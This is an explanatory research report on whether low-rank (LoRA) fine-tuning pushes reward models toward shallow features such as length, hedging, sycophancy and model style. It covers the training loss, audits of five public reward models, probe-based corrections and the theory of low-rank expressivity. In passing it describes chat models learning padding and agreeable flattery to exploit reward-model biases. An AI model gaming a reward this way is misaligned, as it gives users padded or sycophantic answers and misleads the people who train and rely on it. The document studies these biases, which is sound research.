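# Does low-rank fine-tuning push reward models toward shallow preference features?

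## What do reward models, low-rank fine-tuning and shallow features mean?

A reward model is a language model that scores answers instead of writing them. It takes a prompt and a candidate answer and returns one number, which is supposed to be higher for better answers. Developers train reward models on human comparisons of answers, then use the scores to train chat models. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

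Training every weight of a large model is expensive, so many teams use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts how the weights can change. This restriction might lead a reward model to rely on length and formatting, which are easier to detect in an answer than correctness.

### How a reward model works

A reward model is usually built from a backbone, a language model already trained on a large body of text. The backbone reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a hidden state for each one, a long list of numbers that encodes information about the text so far. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers usually add a small linear layer, called the head, to the backbone. The head multiplies the numbers in the last token's hidden state by learned weights and adds up the results to give a single score. The last token comes after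 the prompt and the answer, so its hidden state can contain information about both.

The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair has two answers to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. For example, the prompt might be "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" Answer A explains in three sentences that exercise lowers blood pressure and reduces the fat around the organs, which lowers the risk of diabetes. Answer B reads "Exercise is good for you." A human annotator picks A. Below, x is the prompt, y⁺ is the chosen answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and r(x, y) is the score the reward model gives to an answer y.

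To get from scores to choices, most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength p and that item i beats item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Setting p = eʳ, so that scores can take any value, and dividing through by the chosen answer's strength gives

P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The loss for one pair, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

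L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Suppose the annotator prefers A, and the model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is σ(0.8), or about 0.69, and the loss is about 0.37. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. With a difference of 3, the loss would be only 0.05. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of one minus the predicted probability, so it shrinks from 0.31 at a difference of 0.8 to about 0.05 at a difference of 3. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently therefore have little influence on further training.

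Only the differences between scores matter. As Lambert points out, adding 10 to every score would leave each probability unchanged. The loss includes the annotator's choice but not the reasons for it, so the model can use any property that A has and B lacks to lower the loss.

Once the reward model is ready, the chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) write this training objective as the expected score minus a penalty that grows as the chat model drifts from a fixed earlier version of itself.

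### What LoRA changes

A backbone stores most of what it has learned in weight matrices, grids of numbers that each turn an incoming vector into an outgoing one. Full fine-tuning may alter every number in every grid. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, guessed that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself, and they built the guess into the training method. In the notation now common, each adapted matrix becomes

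W′ = W + (α/r) BA.

The original matrix W, of size d × k, stays frozen. Training changes only B, of size d × r, and A, of size r × k. The weight change ΔW is (α/r)BA, where α is a fixed constant that sets the scale. The rank r is the number of independent directions in which the adapter can change the matrix. BA is a sum of r terms, each of which takes the dot product of the input vector with one row of A and adds a proportional amount of the matching column of B to the output. At r = 1, the adapter's change to the output depends on a single dot product and always lies along a single direction. B starts at zero, so the adapted backbone initially behaves exactly like the original.

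For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16,777,216 weights. An adapter with r = 16 trains 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072, or 1/128 as many. The count is proportional to the rank, so an adapter with r = 1 trains 8,192. The total across a whole model can still be large. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, an experimental article from the AI company Thinking Machines, rank-1 adapters on all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, have about three million trainable weights.

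An adapter's rank doesn't fully describe how much a reward model's training was constrained, because it also matters where the adapters go. Each layer of a backbone has attention matrices, which move information between tokens, and MLP matrices, which process each token's hidden state separately. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices. Hugging Face's *LoRA* documents a popular software library that by default puts rank-8 adapters on only two kinds of attention matrix, the query and value matrices, though a single setting extends them to all linear layers except the output layer. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes LoRA reward models built at Google with adapters on every attention projection. Thinking Machines found that, in ordinary fine-tuning, attention-only adapters of rank 256 did worse than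 MLP-only adapters of rank 128, even though both had nearly the same number of trainable weights.

The head is new and has to learn from scratch, so developers normally train it in full. Users of the training library TRL must list the head as an extra layer when they attach adapters to an ordinary language model, and Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* confirms that all the weights of such extra layers change. Low rank would hardly restrict the head anyway, because the head is a matrix with only one row and so has a rank of at most one. A LoRA reward model can therefore freely reweigh whatever the final hidden state already encodes. LoRA could do harm by restricting how far training can change what that hidden state encodes.

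### Shallow features, shortcuts and reliance

In the exercise example, answer A is better than answer B because it names real benefits and explains one of them. We call the qualities that make an answer better for the prompt its substance. They include correctness, relevance and completeness. Answer A is also longer, but length is a shallow feature, meaning a property that is easy to detect and correlates with preference without making an answer better. Other common candidates are list formatting, technical vocabulary and an agreeable tone.

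A reward model can fit the annotator's choice by scoring either informative answers or long answers higher, and this one pair is not enough to distinguish the two rules. If long answers win most training pairs, the length rule will lower the loss on most of them. Length is then a shortcut if the model uses it because it predicts the labels. In Ye and colleagues' formal account, a model that depends on a shortcut will rank far fewer pairs correctly on new data where substance varies as it did in training but the shallow feature no longer goes with the chosen answer. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data will not expose the problem, because the shortcut works there too.

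A reward model can rely on a shallow feature slightly or heavily. Its reliance is how far its score moves when the feature changes and the substance does not. Correlating scores with length across ordinary answers does not measure this, because longer answers usually contain more. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses counterfactual pairs, two versions of one answer that ideally differ in a single feature. One of its base answers, to the same question about exercise, is "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The stretched version makes the same three points in 41 words instead of ten. If y is the plain version and y′ the stretched one, reliance on length for this pair is r(x, y′) − r(x, y). If the score rose from 0.4 to 1.2, the model would, by the Bradley-Terry formula, give the stretched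 version a 69% chance of being preferred to the plain one.

It is hard to make pairs of answers that differ in only one feature. The 41-word answer also mentions 30 minutes of daily activity and the stress hormone cortisol, so a small part of any rise in score might be justified. Its vocabulary is also more technical. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduce such unintended differences by having a language model rewrite each answer twice, once to add the feature and once to take it out again, so that any effects of rewriting are present in both versions. They also ask people to judge a sample of the pairs, because without a human baseline one could not tell whether a change in score is too large.

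The baseline is needed because longer answers are sometimes better. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes in its discussion of limitations that people often favour detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and that some prompts explicitly ask for length. Three paragraphs are more useful than three sentences to a user who wants a thorough explanation, but most of that text would be padding in an answer to a yes-or-no question.

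The same is true of agreement with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses "sycophancy" only for endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief. Agreeing with a user who is right is a correct answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded three preference datasets with this distinction and found that the largest margins in favour of agreeable answers were often where agreement was appropriate. Whether a feature is shallow therefore depends on the prompt, and a reward model that ignored length and agreement altogether would also be making a mistake.

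*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that accounts for this. It uses a set of school mathematics problems, each with a concise correct answer, a much longer correct answer and an incorrect one. A reward model passes if it picks the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is short or long, so it need not be indifferent to length everywhere. Reliance on length can also be negative on this test, as it was in several newer reward models, which scored long answers lower.

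Audits find length and style biases in reward models in current use. These biases spread to chat models, which train on the reward models' scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists repeated statements, complex formatting and empty phrases among the padding that chat models learn to produce.

### Three claims in one

The claim that low-rank fine-tuning pushes reward models toward shallow features can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

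The strongest reading is that a low-rank update lacks the capacity to express substance. On this view, no choice of A and B would make the score follow correctness or relevance, while a small weight change is enough to pick up length. A single low-rank reward model that demonstrably tracks substance would refute this claim for that rank and that kind of substance. The claim must also be limited to some range of ranks because, as Hu and colleagues observe, adapters on all the matrices roughly recover the expressive power of full fine-tuning once r reaches the full rank of the matrices.

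Even if the capacity claim is false and a good setting of A and B exists, training may find the shallow feature first and never reach that setting. This is more plausible because, according to Lambert, developers usually train reward models for a single pass through the data, which may end before the model learns anything deeper. But full fine-tuning could also learn the shallow feature first, so this counts against LoRA in particular only if the shallow feature's head start is larger with adapters than without. Even then, rank may not be the reason. Thinking Machines reports that training a product of two matrices proceeds differently from training the matrix itself, and that one resulting disadvantage, which appears with large batches, persists at higher rank.

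On the last reading, a trained low-rank reward model relies more on shallow features than a fully fine-tuned one does at matched accuracy, regardless of how training produced this difference. This reliance claim is the one that matters to somebody choosing a training method. Matched accuracy means that both models predict held-out preferences equally well. The condition is needed because a model that has learned less may rely on length for that reason alone, and too few training steps would produce the same result.

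Two reward models can be equally accurate and still rely on different features. If the longer answer was chosen in 70 of 100 held-out pairs, a model that always picks the longer answer gets 70 right. A model that ignores length and judges substance imperfectly might also get 70 right. Padding an answer would raise its score under the first model but not the second, and accuracy alone would not reveal this difference. So the frequent finding that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in accuracy leaves open whether LoRA makes reward models rely more on shallow features. There is some reason to look further, since *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different internal structure.

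One of these claims can be true when another is false. A low-rank model could be able to express substance and still rely more on length because of the order in which it learned. Or models could learn shallow features first under both low-rank and full fine-tuning, to the same degree, in which case reward models would be shallow but LoRA would not be the cause. A direct test would be to train reward models on the same pairs, vary only the rank, match the models for accuracy and compare their scores on counterfactual pairs. No published study appears to have done this. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from classifiers and chat models, and applying it to reward models is an inference.

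## Which shallow features do audits find in reward models?

Length was the first shallow feature to draw wide attention. Singhal and colleagues reported in 2024 that the chosen answers in preference data tend to be longer, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites this to explain why reward models learn to treat length as a proxy for quality. Researchers have since found many more shallow features. *Reward Bias Substitution* mentions overconfidence, agreement with the user, redundant whitespace and made-up supporting details. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures paragraph breaks as well as characters, because language models tend to write in several paragraphs.

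Fein and colleagues tested five public reward models for five biases. Three come from Skywork AI, which applied the same training pipeline to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The Allen Institute for AI built the fourth, also on Llama-3.1-8B. The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small text encoder. Most of the test questions come from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), PlausibleQA (questions with believable wrong answers) and BigBench (mixed reasoning tasks). Every question has a known correct answer, so the auditors could change an answer's wording without changing whether it was correct.

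### Length, hedging and answer order

The length test pairs the same incorrect answer with a concise correct answer and with a long one. The concise answers averaged 171 words, the long ones 477 and the incorrect ones 184. DeBERTa showed the classic bias toward longer answers, picking the concise correct answer 49.5% of the time, about chance, and the long correct answer 83.7% of the time. The four newer models were 7.5 to 25 percentage points less accurate when the correct answer was long. Some of that drop may be justified, since an eight-billion-parameter chat model wrote the long answers and could have made mistakes in the added steps.

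Across the varied answers in the benchmark RewardBench 2, however, the newer models' scores still rose with length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47 (DeBERTa's was 0.61). Longer answers there may be better. But because the results differ between tests, one test is not enough to describe a reward model as biased for or against length.

Hedging lowered accuracy even more than length did in most of the newer models. Fein and colleagues compared a correct answer that began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to a wrong answer stated plainly. The newer models' accuracy fell by 23 to 31 points, averaged over the four collections. On the multiple-choice version of GSM8K, Skywork's Llama model ranked the hedged correct answer above the plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

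Fein and colleagues accept that a direct correct answer is more useful than a hedged one. But they argue that a hedged correct answer should still score higher than a wrong one, and that hedging should raise the score of a wrong answer. When both versions were wrong, the same model scored the hedged version higher in 0.7% of the GSM8K cases. The test answers were only a sentence long, so the hedge made up much of the text. It might matter less in an answer of several paragraphs.

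A reward model scores one answer at a time, so answer order here means the order of the options listed in the prompt. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option through positions A to D and recorded how much accuracy varied. The standard deviation across positions ranged from 0.8 points for Skywork's Llama model on MMLU to 27.7 points for DeBERTa on GSM8K. When the options appeared in running text, DeBERTa did better if the correct one came last, and the newer models generally did better if it came first. The effect depended heavily on the questions, and Skywork's Llama model had a gap of 24 points between first and last position on GSM8K but no gap on BigBench.

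### Agreement and familiar style

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which a reward model already scored the correct option highest. They then added a user's opinion to the prompt, "I think the answer is" followed by one of the options. When the user suggested a wrong option, Skywork's larger Qwen model scored that option highest in 24% of cases, and the Allen Institute's model did so in 58%.

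The table below gives Fein and colleagues' results on length, hedging and sycophancy.

| Reward model | Correct answer wins if concise | Correct answer wins if long | Accuracy lost to hedging | User's wrong suggestion wins | User's correct suggestion wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% | 96% |
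| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% | 84% |
| Allen Institute, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% | 99.6% |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% | 60% |

The last column helps interpret the one before it. The Allen Institute's model almost never dropped a correct answer that the user suggested, so its 58% is a real effect of agreement. DeBERTa dropped the correct answer 40% of the time even when the user had suggested it. Its scores seem to change whenever the prompt changes, so the 63% may reflect that instability as much as sycophancy.

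The fifth bias is toward the style of particular language models. To measure it, Fein and colleagues calculated the probability of each of 4,800 answers under ten language models. They compared each probability with the median for the other models, so a high value means the text is unusually typical of one model. They then correlated these values with the reward models' scores. The correlations were weak, with an average size of about 0.1, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

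This evidence is weaker than that from the other tests because nothing holds the quality of the answers fixed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is fairly capable for its size, and text that resembles its output may be better on average. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *RewardBench 2* by having many reward models rank the same answers, which they collected from eight language models on 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did, and those built on Qwen or Tulu also favored answers from their own family. Differences in quality cannot explain this, since every reward model ranked the same texts. The effect was slight, and it remained when they separated the reward models by training data. So a reward model probably inherits some of its preferences from its backbone. An adapter might preserve more of those preferences than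 full fine-tuning would, but neither audit tested this.

### Which biases a linear probe can remove

Fein and colleagues call length, hedging and answer order low-complexity biases because removing one direction from the hidden state (a few for answer order) reduces them. They call sycophancy and model style high-complexity biases because they resist this correction.

The correction for length starts with pairs of correct answers to the same question, one long and one concise. The auditors run every answer through the reward model and record h, the last token's final hidden state. They average the hidden states of the long answers, subtract the average for the concise ones and scale the difference to length one. The result is a direction p, called a linear probe. Whenever the reward model scores a new answer, they take out the part of the hidden state that lies along p:

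h′ = h − α(p · h)p

The head then scores h′ instead of h. The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 1 removes that part completely. The model's weights don't change. To correct several biases together, the auditors first make the directions perpendicular.

A small example shows why this can work. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, the first tracking length and the second correctness, and the head adds them up. A long wrong answer with hidden state (3, 1) scores 4, and a concise correct one with (1, 2) scores 3. If p points along the first number, the correction turns these states into (0, 1) and (0, 2), so the wrong answer now scores 1 and the correct one 2. In general, the correction changes the score of a linear head with weights w by −α(p · h)(w · p), so it has an effect only if the head gives some weight to the direction p.

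On the length test, the correction raised accuracy with long correct answers from 56.2% to 75.5% for the Allen Institute model and from 71.0% to 81.4% for Skywork's larger Qwen model. Accuracy with concise answers hardly changed in the four newer models. Skywork's Llama model gained only two points, which was not statistically significant. DeBERTa fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which suggests that it had picked the correct answers only because of their length.

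The probe for hedging worked even better, cutting the accuracy lost to hedging to less than two points in each newer model. The results for answer order were more mixed. DeBERTa's variation across positions on GSM8K dropped from 27.7 points to 4.3, but the multiple-choice results for Skywork's Llama model barely changed.

The strength of the correction can matter too. In a related test, Fein and colleagues attached a confidence rating of low, medium or high to each correct answer. They measured the correlation between the rating that earned the best score and whether the reward model ranked the question correctly. Full correction (α = 1) raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's larger Qwen model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork's Llama model. The Llama model's scores had apparently reflected confidence in a sensible way, and the full correction removed useful information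 along with the bias.

Fein and colleagues used RewardBench 2 to test whether the probes damage reward models more generally. Malik and colleagues built this benchmark from 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. In every domain except ties, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The five audited models averaged 70.1% accuracy before any correction, 69.3% after correcting for length, and 69.3% after correcting for length, answer order, hedging and stated confidence together.

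Fein and colleagues conclude that the corrections do no significant harm, but their test allows a loss of up to five points, about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. The Allen Institute's model lost 1.9 points after the length correction and still passed. DeBERTa started at 26.4%, close to chance, so its score had little room to fall. The starting scores are five to seven points higher than those Malik and colleagues report for the three models in both papers, so the changes in score are more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

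In a test closer to how developers use reward models, a small chat model wrote 64 answers to each GSM8K question, and each reward model chose the answer it scored highest. The length correction raised the average share of correct choices from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models, which are newer, changed by 0.2 points or less, so length bias had apparently done little harm to their choice of mathematics answers.

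The same method did not fix sycophancy. Fein and colleagues built a probe from answers that agreed or disagreed with the user's suggestion. For Skywork's larger Qwen model on BigBench, the correction reduced how often a wrong suggestion won from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also reduced how often a correct suggestion won on questions the model had been getting wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. For the Allen Institute's model on GSM8K, the first rate rose from 75.6% to 88.7% and the second fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

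A second analysis supports the division. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the reward model's hidden state to distinguish two kinds of answer, and measured its success on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For long against concise answers, it scored at least 0.996 in the four newer models. After they removed the single direction the classifier used, a new classifier scored between 0.51 and 0.77. For harmful against helpful agreement, the classifier scored only 0.49 to 0.77 even before they removed any direction.

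This result counts against treating sycophancy as a feature as easy as length, but the test was narrow. The classifier had to separate agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one, which requires knowing the answer to the question. Agreement alone may be easy to represent, and Fein and colleagues interpret the low values as a sign that both kinds of agreement share one direction. To avoid sycophancy, a reward model therefore has to combine an easy feature (the answer matches the user's opinion) with a harder one (the opinion is false). If low rank favours easy features, we would expect it to increase reliance on length and hedging. The prediction for sycophancy depends on whether training picks up agreement alone or the combination.

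The probe shows where a feature sits in the finished model, not how training changed the weights, so a bias that lies along one direction of the hidden state is not equivalent to a rank-1 adapter. If the backbone already encoded length, the head alone could have learned to rely on it. Fein and colleagues probed finished reward models but not their backbones, so their results don't show how much of this structure existed before training.

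### Style against substance

The audit's questions all have checkable answers, and Fein and colleagues acknowledge that many important tasks don't. Other tests are closer to ordinary chat. RM-Bench pairs a correct answer with one that contains a small error, sometimes a change of only a few words, and varies the style of both. The correct answer has the more attractive style in the easy pairs, the styles match in the normal pairs, and the wrong answer has the more attractive style in the hard pairs. Since the content stays the same, a drop in accuracy from easy to hard pairs measures reliance on style.

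Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, report results on this benchmark for many reward models, including the three Skywork models that Fein and colleagues audited. A 70-billion-weight model called INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B fell from 92.1% on easy pairs to 54.0% on hard ones. An earlier Skywork model built on Gemma-2-27B fell from 88.9% to 42.1%, so on hard pairs it chose the wrong answer more often than the correct one. The audited models did better to very different degrees:

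| Audited Skywork model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Drop from easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 10.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 21.8 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 35.5 points |

Liu and colleagues trained all three models on the same 26 million preference pairs, so the differences probably come from the backbones. They credit the improvement over older models to careful data selection. The previous Skywork model of the same size, also based on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 49.3% on hard pairs, compared with 86.5% for the new one. Other training settings may also have changed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the 37-point gain shows how much reliance on style can vary between models of the same size and family.

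A reward model that resists one kind of style bias can still be susceptible to another. Skywork's Llama model has the smallest drop on RM-Bench of these three, but it also ranked hedged correct answers below unhedged wrong ones in most of the GSM8K cases.

RewardBench 2 adds a test for arbitrary preferences. Its ties domain has questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and the gap between the right and wrong answers should be larger than any gap among the right ones. If "green" scores far above "red", the difference must come from something other than correctness. Skywork's Llama model scored 81.2 in this domain and its smallest Qwen model 34.0. The test can detect preferences that nobody anticipated, but it does not identify which feature caused the unequal scores.

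Some features are hard to isolate even with careful rewriting. Bharadwaj and colleagues build counterfactual pairs by adding a feature to an answer and then removing it. For vagueness, they first ask a language model to cover more aspects of the topic without giving detail about them, then to go deeper into the most relevant aspect while keeping the answer at roughly the same length. This separates vagueness from length, since broad overviews are often long. But the two versions also differ in how much they explain, which is part of an answer's substance. A reward model that scores the vague version higher makes a worse mistake than one that favors bullet points, because it rewards the appearance of coverage over an actual explanation.

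### How developers trained the audited models

None of the available descriptions states whether any of the five audited models was trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning. The details developers do give are weak evidence at best.

In describing how they trained the three Skywork models, Liu and colleagues list the backbones, a maximum input of 16,000 tokens, a constant learning rate and batches of 10,240 preference pairs, but do not mention adapters. Thinking Machines found that LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning when batches are large, so this batch size would be a surprising choice for LoRA. That makes full fine-tuning more likely but does not prove it.

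The evidence for the Allen Institute for AI's model is similar. Malik and colleagues describe its training data, learning rate and number of passes through the data. Its *Model Card for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2* repeats these details and links to the training code. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 3 × 10⁻⁶. Adapters usually need a rate several times higher than full fine-tuning, so this value also suggests full fine-tuning.

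The page for the oldest model, OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2*, offers the complete weights as one file. This isn't evidence of full fine-tuning, because after LoRA training a developer can add (α/r)BA to the original matrix and publish the sum, which has the same size and format as a fully fine-tuned matrix.

| Audited model | Stated training method | Indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|
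| Three Skywork models | Not stated | Very large batches suggest full fine-tuning |
| Allen Institute, Llama-3.1-8B | Not stated | Low learning rate suggests full fine-tuning |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | Not stated | A complete weight file, which fits either method |

This gap limits what we can learn about rank from the audits. If even one of these models was fully fine-tuned, its biases would show that such biases can arise without low-rank training. The best candidate is the Allen Institute's model, which strongly penalizes long answers and has a high rate of harmful agreement. Even a confirmed case would not show that low rank makes no difference, because the same model trained with adapters might have been more or less biased.

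The Allen Institute's model card lists 18 versions of this reward model, trained with different data, learning rates and numbers of passes. Their scores on RewardBench 2 range from 62.1 to 72.8, but the versions don't vary in rank, so they can't show how rank affects the scores.

Anyone with the files could probably determine whether the institute and the other developers trained these models with low-rank adapters or full fine-tuning, because the backbones are public too. Subtracting a backbone's weight matrix from the matching matrix in the reward model gives the weight change ΔW. If the developer used a rank-16 adapter, ΔW would have a rank of at most 16, apart from small rounding errors. Full fine-tuning would normally produce a much higher rank.

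## Can a low-rank update express what a good reward model needs?

A few lines of algebra show that even a rank-1 update can express substantive features that the backbone already represents in a simple way. It is more plausible that a low-rank update cannot express judgements that the backbone would have to learn to compute.

### Rank 1 is enough to reweigh existing features

Let W be the last weight matrix in the backbone and h the vector that enters it. If the head has weights w, the score is

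r = wᵀWh,

where wᵀ is w written as a row, so that the whole product is a single number. Suppose a better reward would be vᵀh, with some other list of weights v on the entries of h. We then need a weight change ΔW for which wᵀ(W + ΔW) = vᵀ. This one works:

ΔW = w(vᵀ − wᵀW) / ‖w‖²

Here ‖w‖² is wᵀw, the sum of the squared head weights. Multiplying ΔW on the left by wᵀ produces wᵀw, which cancels the denominator and leaves vᵀ − wᵀW. Adding the original wᵀW gives vᵀ. Since ΔW is one column times one row, its rank is at most one. Such a ΔW exists for every v unless the head's weights are all zero.

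The earlier two-number example, with length first and correctness second, illustrates this. The head adds the two numbers, so w = (1, 1). If W leaves its input unchanged, the long wrong answer (3, 1) outscores the concise correct answer (1, 2) by 4 to 3. To score correctness alone, we want v = (0, 1). Then vᵀ − wᵀW is (−1, 0) and ‖w‖² is 2, so ΔW has −½ in both entries of its first column and zeros in the second. The new matrix turns (3, 1) into (1.5, −0.5), which sums to 1, and (1, 2) into (0.5, 1.5), which sums to 2, so the correct answer now scores higher.

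To score length alone, ΔW would need the two −½ entries in its second column instead. That change has the same rank and size, so low rank doesn't favor length here. The required rank doesn't grow if v also gives weight to relevance, completeness and a hundred other features, because the head combines them all into one number.

An adapter on the last matrix can do slightly more than a trained head alone, because ΔW can restore features of h that W discards. No head can recover those features from Wh. In real backbones, each layer adds its output to its input, and a normalisation step rescales the result before the head, so the formula holds only before the rescaling and only for the part of the score that passes through W.

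### When earlier layers must compute something new

The rank-one change doesn't help if no weighting of h separates good answers from bad ones. For example, suppose the prompts are yes-or-no questions. Let s be 1 if the given answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and let t be 1 if the correct answer is yes and 0 if it is no. If h contains s and t but nothing about whether they match, a linear reward has the form as + bt. When the correct answer is yes, "yes" must score higher than "no", so a + b > b and a must be positive. When the correct answer is no, "no" must score higher, so a must be negative. No linear reward can therefore rank the answers correctly on both kinds of question. By contrast, any positive weight on length ranks the longer answer higher on every prompt.

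An earlier layer could solve the problem with one new hidden unit that outputs max(0, s + t − 1), which is 1 only if both s and t are 1. With the reward 2·max(0, s + t − 1) − s, "no" always scores 0, while "yes" scores 1 when the truth is yes and −1 when the truth is no, so the correct answer scores higher in both cases.

This new feature also needs only a low-rank update. The incoming weights of a hidden unit are one row of a weight matrix, and replacing one row is a rank-one change (the −1 needs a bias term or a constant input). Connecting the unit to the rest of the network takes another rank-one change in the next matrix. Replacing the old unit could do some damage if it was useful, but rank alone doesn't prevent the repair. Rank becomes a limit when one layer must compute many new intermediate results at once, as it might to check the steps of a long proof. Checks that must happen one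 after another also need enough layers, and neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning adds any.

We don't know how often reward models face this difficulty. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers that detected length far more easily than harmful agreement. Harmful agreement depends on whether an opinion matches the truth, much as the example depends on whether s matches t. The difference in detection fits the idea that substance needs more new computation than length does. However, the backbone may compute the match in an earlier layer and not pass it on to later ones.

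### What a small rank leaves out

Suppose that full fine-tuning would change some weight matrix by ΔW*. The singular value decomposition shows how closely an adapter of rank r can imitate this change. It splits the matrix into a sum of rank-one terms:

ΔW* = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term takes the part of the input along one direction vᵢ and writes a proportional amount along one output direction uᵢ. The singular value σᵢ is the strength of the term, and the terms run from strongest to weakest. Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models*, state the classical result, usually credited to Eckart and Young. The best approximation of rank r keeps the first r terms, and its squared error, summed over all entries of the matrix, is

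σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

If a weight update has singular values of 5, 2 and 1, their squares add up to 30. A rank-one adapter can capture 25 and leaves 5, or 17%. A rank-two adapter leaves 1, about 3%. The error from using a small rank therefore depends on how quickly the singular values fall. Balzano and colleagues plot the singular values of several small image classifiers, and training changes a few of them a lot and the rest very little. They note that nearly all the theory behind this pattern concerns linear networks. None of the plotted networks was trained on preferences.

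As an example of the capacity claim, if length accounted for the term of strength 5 and correctness for the term of strength 1, the rank-one adapter closest to ΔW* would keep length and drop correctness. But the closest adapter may not give the best reward model. Squared error counts every entry of the matrix equally, while the preference loss depends on how often inputs point along each vᵢ and how strongly each uᵢ affects the score, so a weak term could decide more comparisons than a strong one.

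The two features also need not use separate rank-one terms at the last matrix, where a single term can carry both to the head. They would compete for rank in earlier layers if later layers had to receive them along separate directions to combine them. One could test this by truncating the weight changes of a fully fine-tuned reward model to progressively lower rank and seeing which features its scores stop following.

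### How much rank guarantees an exact match

In *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zeng and Lee (2023) derived what rank is enough for an adapted network to reproduce a target network exactly. The target could be a fully fine-tuned reward model, or an ideal one that nobody has trained.

Zeng and Lee start with a frozen network of L square matrices and no nonlinearities, so the network multiplies its input by W_L⋯W₁. The target multiplies its input by a single matrix, and E is the difference between that matrix and the frozen product. If each layer gets an adapter of rank R, each adapter adds a piece of rank at most R to the product, and the L pieces together can reach rank RL. They prove that the best choice of adapters leaves an error of exactly σ_{RL+1}(E), the size of the strongest term of E that no longer fits. Error here is the largest factor by which the leftover difference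 can stretch an input. The match is perfect once RL is at least the rank of E. If E has rank 64 and the network has 32 layers, adapters of rank 2 are enough.

The proof places each piece of E by inverting the layers before and after it, so the frozen matrices and some of the adapted products must be invertible. Matrices with random entries meet this condition with probability one.

The next result covers fully connected networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The frozen network has L layers, the target has L̄ layers, and all layers have the same width D. Zeng and Lee divide the frozen layers into groups of M = L/L̄ (rounded down) and let each group imitate one target layer. Within each group, they raise the biases of all but the last layer high enough that no unit receives a negative value. These layers then act linearly, so the first result applies. For each target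 layer, the relevant quantity is the rank of the difference between its weight matrix and the product of its group's weight matrices. The largest of these ranks, divided by M and rounded up, is a sufficient rank for the update.

For random networks, a rank of D/M is enough, where D is the width and M is the number of frozen layers per target layer. A frozen network with 32 layers of width 4096 could therefore match a four-layer target with adapters of rank 4096/8 = 512. Those adapters have about 134 million trainable weights, twice as many as the target's matrices, so a low-rank update doesn't express more than its number of trainable weights would suggest. A frozen network that already resembles the target can need a much lower rank, because the differences to be corrected have lower rank.

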